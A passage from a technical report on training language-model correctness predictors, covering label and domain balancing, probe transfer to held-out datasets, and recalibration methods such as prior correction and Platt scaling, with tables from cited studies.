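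Of these targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew the same number of answers for each of the 100 possible values. The rarest value had 349 answers, so they kept 34,900 out of about 1.8 million. They wanted to give later reinforcement learning a wide range of confidences to explore. They balanced the values across the whole pool rather than within each domain.

| After fine-tuning | Unbalanced targets | Balanced targets |
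|---|---|---|
| Share of confidences at the extremes | 75.6% | 14.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.142 |
| Brier score | 0.166 | 0.173 |
| AUROC | 0.817 | 0.799 |

Balancing spread out the confidences but barely changed their quality. Calibration error improved slightly, while the Brier score and AUROC got slightly worse. Wang and colleagues say the figures come from a single set of test problems, but the balanced model's figures match their average over eight maths benchmarks.

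Every wrong answer has a target below 0.5 and every right one a target above it, so drawing equally from all 100 target values makes exactly half the answers right. It also makes right and wrong answers equally common at every success rate between 0 and 1. The average target then falls from 0.90 to 0.70 for the problem solved in 45 of 50 attempts, and rises from 0.10 to 0.30 for one solved in 5 of 50. Balancing therefore pulls the model's confidence towards 50%.

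The results on GSM8K fit this. Qwen3-8B got about 95% of those problems right, and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.31 after the balanced fine-tuning. Its Brier score of 0.259 was worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. The paper gives no separate GSM8K result for the unbalanced model, so other parts of the fine-tuning may have contributed.

### Balancing inside each domain

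A probe that outputs a probability and trains on fractions doesn't need bins. Its log loss for a target t has one term for a correct answer, multiplied by t, and one for an incorrect answer, multiplied by 1 − t. The developer can therefore weight the two terms as in per-domain label balancing, using the domain's average target in place of its base accuracy.

Bins are useful when a language model learns to write its confidence as text. Its loss then depends on the written digits, and there is no second term to weight. Such a model also learns which numbers are common in each domain, so the spread of the targets matters as well as their average. No published study appears to have tested the following procedure on self-knowledge predictors, but it follows from the same algebra:

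1. Choose one set of bins for all domains. With 10 samples per question, three bins are enough: 0 to 0.2, 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.8 to 1.
2. Count the training questions in each bin, separately for each domain.
3. Within each domain, give every bin the same total weight.
4. Calculate each domain's weighted average target.
5. Move weight between the top and bottom bins until that average is the same in every domain, for example 0.5.

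The last two steps matter because targets within a bin still differ between domains. Here are two made-up domains with 1,000 questions each:

| Bin | Easy domain: questions | Average target | Final share of weight | Hard domain: questions | Average target | Final share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 | 0.12 | 41% | 700 | 0.03 | 29% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 120 | 0.60 | 33% | 200 | 0.45 | 33% |
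| 0.8 to 1 | 850 | 0.97 | 26% | 100 | 0.90 | 38% |

The average targets start at 0.90 and 0.20. Weighting the bins equally moves them to 0.56 and 0.46, so a predictor can still improve its predictions by recognising the domain. The final shares bring both averages to 0.50.

### When bins are too thin

In the easy domain, each question in the bottom bin gets about 45 times the weight of one in the top bin, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 150. A bin should hold at least roughly 30 questions, though that minimum is a judgement, not a measured threshold. If a bin has fewer, the developer can merge it with its neighbour or lower the domain's total weight. A domain with no questions in its top or bottom bin, as could happen with SimpleQA, is better left out of training.

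Narrow bins run out of questions quickly. When Wang and colleagues drew equally from 100 target values, they kept under 2% of their answers, and they had only one pool. Balancing the same 100 values within each of ten domains would mean filling 1,000 groups.

Bins can also be too narrow for the number of samples. If the model's true accuracy is 90% on every question in a domain, about 7% of the questions will score 7 or less out of 10 by chance. Balancing would give those questions much more weight, although they are no harder than the rest. One remedy is to use five answers to assign the question to a bin and the other five to calculate its target. Luck in the first five then doesn't affect the target, and the averages in step 4 show how much the weighting has really changed.

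## Effects on discrimination in domains left out of training

No published experiment appears to have changed only the balancing of a correctness predictor's training data and then measured AUROC on a held-out domain. Experiments on unseen domains have varied other things, such as which datasets go into the training pool and what the probe takes as input. Their results are still relevant to balancing because they show how much balancing could possibly reduce the drop in AUROC on a new domain.

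### The nearest experiments

The closest match is *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), which predicts whether each object that a model mentions in an image caption is really in the image. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption and to appear only once, so a classifier can do well from position and repetition alone, much as a lookup does well from the domain. *HaloProbe* therefore trains its main classifier on data in which correct and invented objects are equally common at every combination of position and repetition. A second, very small classifier estimates from position and repetition how likely an object is to be correct, and the final probability combines the outputs of both classifiers. This is per-domain label balancing followed by prior correction, with caption position in place of the domain.

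In the comparison version, the main classifier was trained on the unbalanced data and there was no second classifier. A language model then deleted the objects that each version flagged. With the full method, 17.6% of the captions still mentioned an invented object, against 28.8% with the unbalanced version. When captions were generated more randomly, the figures were 15.6% and 23.2%. When the classifier only chose among candidate captions, the two versions were almost equal, at 25.2% and 25.5%.

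An ideal classifier would reach the same probabilities either way, so these gains must come from the limitations of real classifiers. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of balancing from that of the correction, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

Other studies vary the label proportions within a single dataset. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a small set of labelled examples to guide a detector of untruthful answers. On TruthfulQA, the detector's AUROC was 0.842 when those examples had the natural proportions of truthful and untruthful answers and 0.828 when they were balanced. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it was 0.858 with natural proportions and 0.825 with balanced ones. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), a probe for knowledge errors in medical reasoning gave similar results with any weight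 from 2 to 5 on the rarer label, which is consistent with the algebra for a single pool.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trains spam detectors on emails, with balanced and unbalanced labels, and tests them on text messages. But the emails form one domain, so balancing labels globally is the same as balancing them within each domain. Steyvers and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on three held-out datasets, but did not train a version without the trimming.

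### More training domains: the P(IK) experiment

The oldest relevant evidence is from the 2022 study that introduced P(IK). The researchers fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter language model to predict its own success, training one version on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for a missing word in a passage. They computed AUROC separately for each test task, so differences in accuracy between tasks can't inflate the scores.

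| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks | Part of the four-task mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | Yes |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | Yes |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | Yes |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | Yes |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | No |

The large gain on LAMBADA shows that a predictor does better on a task it has trained on. Only GSM8K was absent from both training sets, and AUROC on it rose by 0.13. This is decent evidence that a more varied training pool helps on a new domain, though it comes from one task. The study counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly more than half the time. Few GSM8K problems met that threshold, so the AUROC rests on a small number of positive examples.

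The gain does not show whether balancing helps. The study does not report balancing labels or task sizes, and the two versions differed in the variety of their training questions and probably in the number. The arithmetic in the mixture is also similar to school maths problems.

A test with hints suggests that the predictor did more than recognise GSM8K problems. The researchers added part of a worked solution to each problem, and P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of it. P(IK) was lower with wrong hints than with right ones, and it fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. A predictor that only recognised the domain would give all these versions the same score. The predictor trained on four tasks responded more consistently than the one trained only on trivia, especially to partial hints.

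### What a probe loses outside its own dataset

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on about 1,000 questions from each of seven benchmarks. Three benchmarks have short factual answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two have yes-or-no answers, and two are multiple-choice. The researchers used 80% of the questions from each benchmark for training and 20% for testing. They kept the share of correct answers the same in both parts but did not balance the labels.

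They trained each probe on one benchmark and tested it on the same benchmark, on another with the same answer format, and on benchmarks with a different format. These are four of the 19 inputs:

| Input to the probe | Same benchmark (average of five models) | Another benchmark, same format (Qwen-3-8B) | Different format (Qwen-3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
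| Activations at the last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Share of attention on the question instead of the answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Three summary numbers | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The first column covers more models than the other two, so only the second and third columns are directly comparable. From the second to the third, discrimination falls by 0.16 to 0.27 for the best inputs.

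The domain shortcut can't explain that fall, because a probe trained on one benchmark can't learn to predict correctness from which benchmark a question comes from. The probe fails on other benchmarks because the signs of a correct answer differ between trivia questions and yes-or-no questions, and reweighting correct and incorrect answers can't change that. Balancing can recover at most the part of the loss that pooling benchmarks causes.

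The three summary numbers kept almost all their discrimination. Two measure how much the activations differ between layers, and the third is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. A probe with three inputs can learn little that is peculiar to one benchmark. The result is less robust than it looks, because the ranking of the inputs changed substantially with a second model, Gemma-3-12B, and some of the single-number summaries reversed direction between training benchmarks.

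Srey and colleagues found that replacing their linear probes with small neural networks improved results from the weaker inputs on the training benchmark but usually lowered AUROC on other benchmarks. This is good evidence for starting with a linear probe. They also found that 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit on the training benchmark, which suggests that discarding examples through subsampling may do little harm.

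Some other kinds of probe transfer just as unevenly. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trains probes to recognise questions that have no answer. Their average AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98 within a dataset, and they scored between 0.77 and 0.97 when trained on one set of unanswerable maths problems and tested on another. Probes trained on questions that nobody knows the answer to scored 0.46 to 0.57 on one of those maths sets.

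*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests correctness probes across three datasets without refitting them, and measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common label. For a Llama model, this margin was 18.9 points within a dataset and 15.2 points on the other two. For Gemma and Qwen models, the average margin on other datasets was negative. This is weaker evidence about discrimination, because a probe that keeps its cut-off from an easy dataset can lose accuracy on a hard one without ranking the questions any worse.

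Srey and colleagues also trained probes on all seven benchmarks together, about 7,000 answers. Each benchmark supplied about the same number, so the domain sizes were almost perfectly balanced, but the researchers did not compare this pool with an uneven one. They tested the probes on individual claims from longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. With Qwen-3-8B, the pooled probes that used summaries of the model's internal signals were among the best methods on average. With Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training often did as well or better, and probes using some inputs performed close to chance on some subjects.

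Pooled benchmarks could at least be used without labelling the new material. With Qwen-3-8B, a linear probe trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.782 on similar biographies and 0.620 on average over eight other sets of texts. The entropy of the model's predictions, which needs no labels, had an AUROC of 0.682 on those eight sets.

### Question-only probes across datasets

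The probes above could see the answer. A question-only probe has less to work with, so one might expect it to depend more on the kind of question. Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on TriviaQA by a very simple method. They averaged the activations of the questions that the model answered correctly, did the same for the incorrect ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A question's score is its position along that direction. They compared this with a classifier that reads only an encoding of the question from a separate text model. Averaged over their six language models, the AUROCs were:

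| Test dataset | Direction in the model's activations | Classifier on the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training dataset) | 0.776 | 0.807 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.749 | 0.657 |
| Countries of cities | 0.842 | 0.683 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.834 | 0.444 |
| Olympic medals | 0.665 | 0.613 |
| GSM8K | 0.557 | 0.575 |

The text classifier was slightly better than the activation probe on trivia and clearly worse on most of the other datasets. It was below chance on simple arithmetic, where the clues it had learned from trivia tended to predict the wrong outcome. The model's activations evidently contain a more general signal, but it did not extend to GSM8K. Each probe trained on one of the other datasets worked reasonably well on its own dataset, so the activations for GSM8K questions do contain some information about success, but the direction learned from trivia doesn't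 capture it.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested transfer between three maths benchmarks: GSM8K, AIME and MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500. They trained linear question-only probes for seven combinations of model and reasoning effort, one benchmark at a time. The average AUROCs on the two larger test sets were:

| Trained on | Tested on MATH | Tested on GSM8K |
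|---|---|---|
| MATH (6,000 questions) | 0.832 | 0.688 |
| GSM8K (4,784 questions) | 0.685 | 0.715 |
| AIME (598 questions) | 0.672 | 0.597 |

On average, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.03 lower on GSM8K than a probe trained on GSM8K itself, while a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.15 lower on MATH than one trained on MATH. This difference may arise because MATH covers a wider range of difficulty than GSM8K's school word problems. AIME was a weak source, possibly because of its size. The loss varied widely between models. For a small Qwen model, the GSM8K probe scored 0.796 on MATH, close to the 0.844 of a probe trained on MATH. For gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, the corresponding scores were 0.540 and 0.850.

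The results with AIME as the test set are too unreliable to use. The set has 30 questions, and the small Qwen model solved only one, so the GSM8K probe's AUROC of 1.000 means that it gave that question the highest score. The AUROC of 0.214 for gpt-oss-20b at high effort depends on only two wrong answers.

A predictor that transfers to a new domain may do so by recognising hard problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained predictors on solutions to algorithm puzzles and tested them on everyday programming tasks, and vice versa. The predictors still judged fairly well whether a program was correct, largely because they identified the problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking several solutions to the same problem. This is a serious drawback for a system that must choose among a model's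 attempts, but not for a predictor that sees only the question, since it can judge only the question's difficulty.

### How balancing could help or hurt on a new domain

Cencerrado and colleagues' method lets us derive how balancing affects a probe on an unseen domain. No experiment has tested the derivation below on self-knowledge predictors.

Take the pool of three equal domains with base accuracies of 90%, 50% and 10%. Of the correct answers, 60% come from the first domain, 33% from the second and 7% from the third. For the incorrect answers the shares are reversed. The difference between the two overall averages then splits exactly into two parts:

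direction = ⅓ × (δ₉₀ + δ₅₀ + δ₁₀) + 0.53 × (m₉₀ − m₁₀)

Each δ is the difference between the average correct and average incorrect activation within one domain. Each m is the midpoint between those two averages, which roughly marks where the domain lies among the activations. The first part is the average of the within-domain differences. The second part points from the hard domain to the easy one, which is the direction of the domain shortcut.

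Global label balancing leaves this direction unchanged, because an average doesn't depend on how many examples go into it. Domain-size balancing also leaves it unchanged, because the domains are already the same size. Per-domain label balancing makes each domain's share of the correct answers equal to its share of the incorrect ones, so the second part is zero, leaving only the average of the δs.

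On a new domain, the second part scores each question by how much it resembles the easy training domain. Suppose the first part alone would separate the mean scores of right and wrong answers there by one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 if the scores are normally distributed. If the second part adds independent variation with the same standard deviation, unrelated to correctness, AUROC falls to 0.69. If the standard deviation of that variation is twice as large, AUROC falls to 0.62.

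But resemblance to an easy domain could also be informative. In the equal-size case, the second part improves the combined score if its AUROC on the new domain is above about 0.62. It could exceed that on a new set of maths problems, where questions that look like GSM8K probably are easier, but it is less likely to on a law exam. Seo and colleagues' small text model, which uses only the wording, scored 0.58 on subject areas absent from its training.

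The number of training domains affects how likely the difference between easy and hard domains is to carry over to a left-out domain. With only GSM8K and SimpleQA, the direction from hard to easy includes everything that distinguishes word problems from obscure facts, including length, layout and topic. With fifty domains, the accidental features of any one domain largely average out, leaving what easy domains have in common, which is more likely to hold for a new domain. Balancing labels within each domain should therefore help most when there are a few very different domains, and may discard a useful signal when there are many.

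Domains with few errors also weaken the case for balancing. In a domain with 970 correct and 30 incorrect answers, the estimate of δ has nearly nine times the variance of an estimate from 500 of each. Giving that domain the same weight as the others adds this noise to the averaged direction, and the noise carries over when the direction is applied to a new domain. Lowering the domain's total weight reduces this noise.

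The average of the δs also may not be useful in other domains. Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, apart from a few pairs such as cities and notable people. Averaging three unrelated directions gives a probe that works moderately well on each of their domains but may be no better than chance on a fourth.

Experiments on other classifiers support only part of the argument for balancing. Idrissi et al. and Schrouff et al. improved accuracy on the worst group by balancing labels within groups, but their classifiers had seen every test group in training. Their tests changed how often each label occurred in a group, whereas a new domain also changes the questions. The finding that balancing can stop a classifier from relying on a group it knows about still applies.

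The malicious-prompt study *When Benchmarks Lie* found that removing information about the source dataset from the activations slightly worsened average performance on datasets left out of training. The study didn't change the label proportions, so it doesn't settle how balancing affects performance on those datasets, but it is a reason not to assume that less domain information improves transfer.

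The theory and the indirect evidence make it plausible that balancing labels within each domain would give a modest gain for a linear probe on a few dissimilar domains. They give no reason to expect a gain from balancing labels globally. The effect of balancing domain sizes is uncertain, because it changes how much each δ contributes but does not remove the shortcut.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

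A decisive experiment would train the same predictor on the same graded questions under each of the four schemes, holding out one domain at a time. The main difficulty is isolating the effect of balancing. Per-domain subsampling discards examples, so a comparison with the full pool would partly reflect the smaller training set. It also shrinks the domains with the fewest errors, so domain sizes change along with correct-answer rates.

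A suitable design could use twelve domains with base accuracies between 20% and 80%, and 1,000 graded questions in each. To give domain-size balancing something to correct, six domains would supply 400 training examples and six only 100. About 60% of the natural pool should be correct, because global label balancing would otherwise change nothing. Each scheme then uses 3,000 examples:

| Scheme | Examples per domain | Correct answers within a domain |
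|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 400 or 100 | Natural share |
| Domain-size balancing | 250 | Natural share |
| Global label balancing | Roughly 400 or 100 | Natural odds times one constant, so that half the pool is correct |
| Per-domain label balancing | 400 or 100 | Half |

The limits on base accuracy ensure that each domain has enough examples of its rarer label for per-domain balancing. A domain at 20% has 200 correct answers among its 1,000, which is the number a balanced set of 400 needs. Leaving out one domain reduces each training set to roughly 2,600 to 2,900 examples, depending on the scheme and the domain. That is probably enough for a simple probe, since Cencerrado and colleagues used 2,560 trivia questions to match the result from 48,540. A second round with reweighting instead of subsampling would show whether the method of balancing matters.

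The measure is the difference in AUROC between two schemes on all 1,000 questions of the same held-out domain, averaged over the twelve domains. If that difference varies between domains with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% interval around the average is about ±0.03. With seven domains, as in Srey and colleagues' study, it is about ±0.05, so an effect of the size the derivation suggests could go undetected.

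Only some of the held-out domains should share an answer format with the training domains, because format made so much difference in that study. Each result would be easier to interpret alongside the results of a probe trained on the held-out domain itself and a classifier that sees only the wording, trained on the same source and tested on the same target. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calls this classifier a transfer floor.

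The floor, meaning the score that wording alone would give, can be far from chance. In that paper, a wording-only classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another got 0% right on statements that one is smaller, because the same pairs of numbers now had the opposite answer. A probe on the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model scored 7% on that test, slightly above the floor, though 7% alone would look like a failure to transfer. For the balancing experiment, the floor should be computed under all four schemes. If per-domain label balancing raises the floor as much as it raises the probe's score, the gain comes from better use of the wording.

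A measure from *When Benchmarks Lie* could show why a scheme works. For each input feature, the researcher divides its coefficient in a classifier trained without one dataset by its coefficient in the full classifier, then takes the smallest ratio across datasets. A smallest ratio near 1 means the feature works the same way whichever dataset is missing, while one near or below zero means the feature depends on one dataset being included. If per-domain label balancing removes the shortcut as the derivation predicts, fewer features should have low ratios. The comparison should exclude features with tiny coefficients, since their ratios are mostly noise.

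The researchers should also fix their criteria before the first run, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* did for its transfer tests. It counted an average transfer AUROC of 0.65 or less, or a drop of at least 0.20, as evidence against a shared signal, and four of its six models met that criterion. Here, the researchers could count a balancing scheme as better only if its average gain over no balancing exceeds 0.03 and the interval excludes zero.

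If per-domain label balancing improves discrimination on new domains and global balancing doesn't, the predictor's reliance on resemblance to easy domains was harming discrimination. If all four schemes discriminate equally well, the choice among them matters mainly for calibration. If training without balancing works best, resemblance to easy domains was a useful signal, and developers should keep it.

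The experiment would need few resources. Four schemes and twelve held-out domains require 48 probes per language model, and Cencerrado and colleagues trained each of their probes in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Nearly all the work would be generating and grading 12,000 answers.

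## Restoring calibrated probabilities after balancing

Balancing labels within each domain makes a predictor's average output close to 50% in every training domain, regardless of how often the language model answers correctly there. Its probabilities are therefore too low in easy domains and too high in hard ones. A service that declines to answer whenever the probability is under 50% would refuse many questions the model can answer correctly and attempt many that the model usually gets wrong.

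The size of the error can be predicted from the outcome's original frequency. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated patients of whom 30%, 10% or 1% had a medical outcome, resampled the training data until half the patients had it, and fitted logistic regressions. They computed the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every predicted log-odds so that the predictions are right on average for new patients. The median intercept was −0.7 or lower at 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The algebra of weighting predicts shifts equal to the log-odds of those frequencies, which are −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60. Models trained on the unbalanced data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03.

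### Prior correction

Prior correction reverses the shift:

corrected log-odds = predictor's log-odds + log[b / (1 − b)] − log[t / (1 − t)]

Here b is the language model's base accuracy in the domain where the predictor is in use, and t is the share of correct answers in the training data after balancing. Full balancing makes t 50%, so the last term is zero. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same rule for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its training frequency, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

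Suppose a predictor trained on balanced domains outputs 0.6, or odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In a domain with 90% base accuracy, the base odds of a correct answer are 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the corrected odds are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 and the probability is 13.5/14.5 = 0.93. In a domain with 10% base accuracy, the corrected odds are 1.5/9 = 0.17 and the probability is 0.14.

| Balanced predictor's output | Corrected, 90% domain | Corrected, 50% domain | Corrected, 10% domain |
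|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

If the developer had balanced every domain to 70% correct instead of 50%, an output of 0.6 would be corrected to 0.85 in the domain where 90% of answers are correct. After global label balancing, a single constant corrects the outputs for the whole pool. Domain-size balancing needs no correction for questions whose domain the predictor can recognise.

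The correction adds the same amount to every question in a domain, so it can't change within-domain AUROC. It usually raises pooled AUROC, since it restores the differences between domains.

Saerens and colleagues assume that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in training and in use. This is guaranteed for a training domain if the developer chose examples only by whether the answer was correct, but not for a new domain.

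Even in a training domain, the formula can overshoot if the predictor doesn't recognise the domain. In the earlier example of datasets A and B, the language model gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, and A differs only in having more easy questions. A balanced predictor that sees only the question type outputs 86% and 14%. Adding A's base-accuracy term raises these to 93% and 28%. The balanced predictions already reflect the difference in difficulty, so the correction counts it twice. The average prediction on A is then 77%, but the real accuracy is 70%.

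A safer method than the formula is to choose the constant that makes the average corrected prediction equal the base accuracy. For dataset A, this constant is 0.18 instead of 0.85, and the predictions become 88% and 17%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues corrected their models this way, refitting only the constant on the original training data. The median calibration intercepts were then between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling left only about 25 cases of each kind to fit a model with 24 predictors.

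### Where the base accuracy comes from

For a domain in the training pool, the developer can compute the base accuracy from the graded training questions. A new domain needs its own estimate, preferably from a random sample of its questions.

With 50 graded questions and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or about 4 points. If the accuracy estimate were one standard error too low or too high, the output of 0.6 would be corrected to 0.90 or 0.96 instead of 0.93. In a domain with 50% accuracy, the standard error with 50 questions is about 7 points, and the same output would be corrected to between 0.53 and 0.67 for estimates within one standard error.

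Small samples can also make the formula fail when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If the language model is right 98% of the time, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 50 questions contains no errors, and the formula then returns a probability of 1 for every question. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary incorrect answer to the counts avoids this, giving an estimated accuracy of 51/52, or 98%. A developer with only ten labels can also use the average accuracy on the training domains. If that average is 60%, the developer could add five imaginary questions, three answered correctly and two incorrectly. Nine correct answers out of ten would then give an estimate of 12/15, or 80%. The number of added questions should be small when accuracies differ between domains as much as they do between SimpleQA and GSM8K.

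Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate the base accuracy from unlabelled questions:

1. Start with the share of correct answers in the balanced training data, 50%.
2. Correct the predictor's output on every new question, using the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected outputs as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a balanced predictor gives easy-looking questions a 75% chance of being answered correctly and hard-looking ones 25%, and 70% of the questions in a new domain look easy. The average output is 60%, which is the first estimate of the domain's correct-answer rate. Adjusting the predictor's outputs for this rate raises them to 82% and 33%, so the second estimate is their average, 67%. Repeating the adjustment gives 72%, then 76%, and the estimate eventually settles at 90%.

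That is the right answer if correctly answered questions look easy as often in the new domain as in training, and the same is true of incorrectly answered ones. But suppose questions in the new domain look easy only because they are short, and the language model gets half of them right whether they look easy or hard. The procedure still returns 90%, and the corrected outputs are 96% for easy-looking questions and 75% for hard-looking ones. Correction raises the Brier score from 0.31 to 0.42.

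In their own test, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers from two artificial classes and estimated the class frequencies in sets of 1,000 new cases. The average estimate was 14.7% when the true frequency was 10%, and 85.6% when it was 90%. Both estimates were too close to 50%, the frequency in the training set. Correcting an output of 0.6 with the estimate of 14.7% would give 0.21, while the true 10% would give 0.14. The conditions were favourable because the test sets differed from the training data only in their class proportions.

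The method also needs a predictor that is calibrated at its training proportions, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every log-odds by the same number, isn't enough. The method averages predictions at every step, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling leaves a systematic gap between the average prediction and the true class proportions. A developer should check the balanced predictor's calibration on validation data with the same balanced proportions before using the method.

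*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that labelled data from one domain and unlabelled data from another cannot guarantee calibration in the second without some further assumption. For some pairs of domains that look identical without labels, every procedure has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of the two.

Without a credible estimate of base accuracy, the cautious choice is to leave the balanced outputs uncorrected and treat them as rankings. An output of 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25, and correcting with a wrong guess at the base accuracy can give a much worse score.

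*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) describes another option, a language model trained to read 20 unlabelled questions and predict how accurate another model's answers would be above each confidence level. The training examples were 20,000 random mixtures of domains, such as 80% biology and 20% history. On new mixtures of MMLU subjects, the method found a confidence threshold that gave at least 90% accuracy in 85% of cases, compared with 64% for a single curve fitted to all subjects. Much of the improvement probably comes from recognising subjects seen in training. If so, the method still uses the domain shortcut, but outside the predictor, where a developer can inspect it and switch it off.

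### Calibrators and domain terms

Calibration over a whole pool can hide large errors in its parts. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-65B had a lower calibration error on MMLU as a whole than on most of its 57 subjects, because overconfidence in some cancelled underconfidence in others. Fitting a separate calibrator for each domain addresses this. Platt scaling, for example, multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds a constant, both fitted on labelled answers.

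Platt scaling's slope can correct predictions that are too extreme, an error that prior correction leaves in place. A calibration slope below 1 indicates this error, which is common when a model has few training examples. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' study of ovarian tumours, undersampling gave an ordinary logistic regression a calibration slope of 0.85, compared with 0.99 without balancing. In a new domain where the scores carry no information, an ideal Platt fit would have a slope of zero and predict the base accuracy for every question, whereas prior correction would keep the meaningless differences between scores. In *MASH-Bench* (2026), a test of classifiers for mass-shooting risk, the classifiers never identified a "VeryHigh" case on one data source, even after their outputs were corrected with the true class frequencies.

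Calibrators that fit more numbers need more labels. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judge whether another model's answers are correct, which are similar to answer-reading predictors. Temperature scaling with 16 labelled answers from the new dataset did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old dataset. Fitting only one number therefore seems sensible for very small samples. After balancing, however, that number should be the constant rather than the temperature, because temperature scaling can't move a prediction across 50%. A score of 0.6 in a domain with 10% accuracy would stay above 50%.

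*RAGScope* (2026), which detects unsupported claims in answers based on retrieved documents, gives some idea of how many labels a full refit needs. A calibrator using several features had an AUROC of 0.879 on pooled data but 0.466, slightly worse than chance, on sources left out of training. Refitting it on 25 labels from each source raised the AUROC to 0.639, about level with a simple signal that needs no training (0.644). The AUROC reached 0.665 with 50 labels and 0.685 with 200.

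Better calibration within a domain doesn't imply better discrimination. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it could answer each SimpleQA question and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The Brier score was 0.60. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to accuracies, reduced it to 0.028 using SimpleQA training questions. The calibrator had learned little beyond the model's 3.1% accuracy, since always predicting that number would score at most 0.030, and the recalibrated scores had a rank correlation of −0.06 with the model's actual success on each question.

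Another approach is to build the domain into the predictor:

log-odds of a correct answer = score for the question + term for the domain

This resembles adding each domain's known base-accuracy term during training, except that the developer supplies only the domain's name and fits the term together with the question's score, on data in its natural proportions. In a training domain, the result is calibrated on average without any later correction. The question's score could absorb part of the domain's accuracy, because moving a constant between the score and the domain term leaves their sum unchanged. Penalising large coefficients in the question's score, but not in the domain terms, makes the domain term capture that accuracy instead. A new domain has no term, so the developer must estimate one the same way as in prior correction.

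| Method | Numbers to estimate per domain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | One, the base accuracy | Keeps scores that are too extreme or uninformative |
| Platt scaling | Two, a slope and a constant | Needs more labels |
| Domain term in the predictor | One, learned in training | Has no term for a new domain |

Domains can also overlap. A question might belong to MMLU, to history and to a group of unusually long questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) argues for confidence scores that are calibrated within many such groups at once, because a model's accuracy on state capitals and on academic citations can differ widely. The domain-term approach can be extended to overlapping groups by giving each group its own term. If the developer fits these terms without a penalty, the average prediction equals the observed accuracy in every group on the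 fitting data, even where groups overlap. This is weaker than full calibration, which requires predictions to match accuracy at every confidence level.

### Base accuracy carried into a new dataset

Without balancing, a predictor can carry the accuracy of its training data into a dataset where it is badly wrong. Yang and colleagues trained linear question-only probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. Their Brier score compares each prediction with the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct:

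| Probe trained on | Tested on | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SimpleQA | GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA | SimpleQA | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | SimpleQA | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The gpt-oss-20b results are close to what the probes would score if they transferred only the base accuracy of their training dataset. The model answers 3.9% of SimpleQA and 95.8% of GSM8K questions correctly. Predicting one dataset's accuracy for every question in the other would give a Brier score between 0.84 and 0.88, and both probes fall in that range. Knowing only the correct base accuracy, a developer could have predicted 3.9% for every SimpleQA question and scored 0.04 or better.

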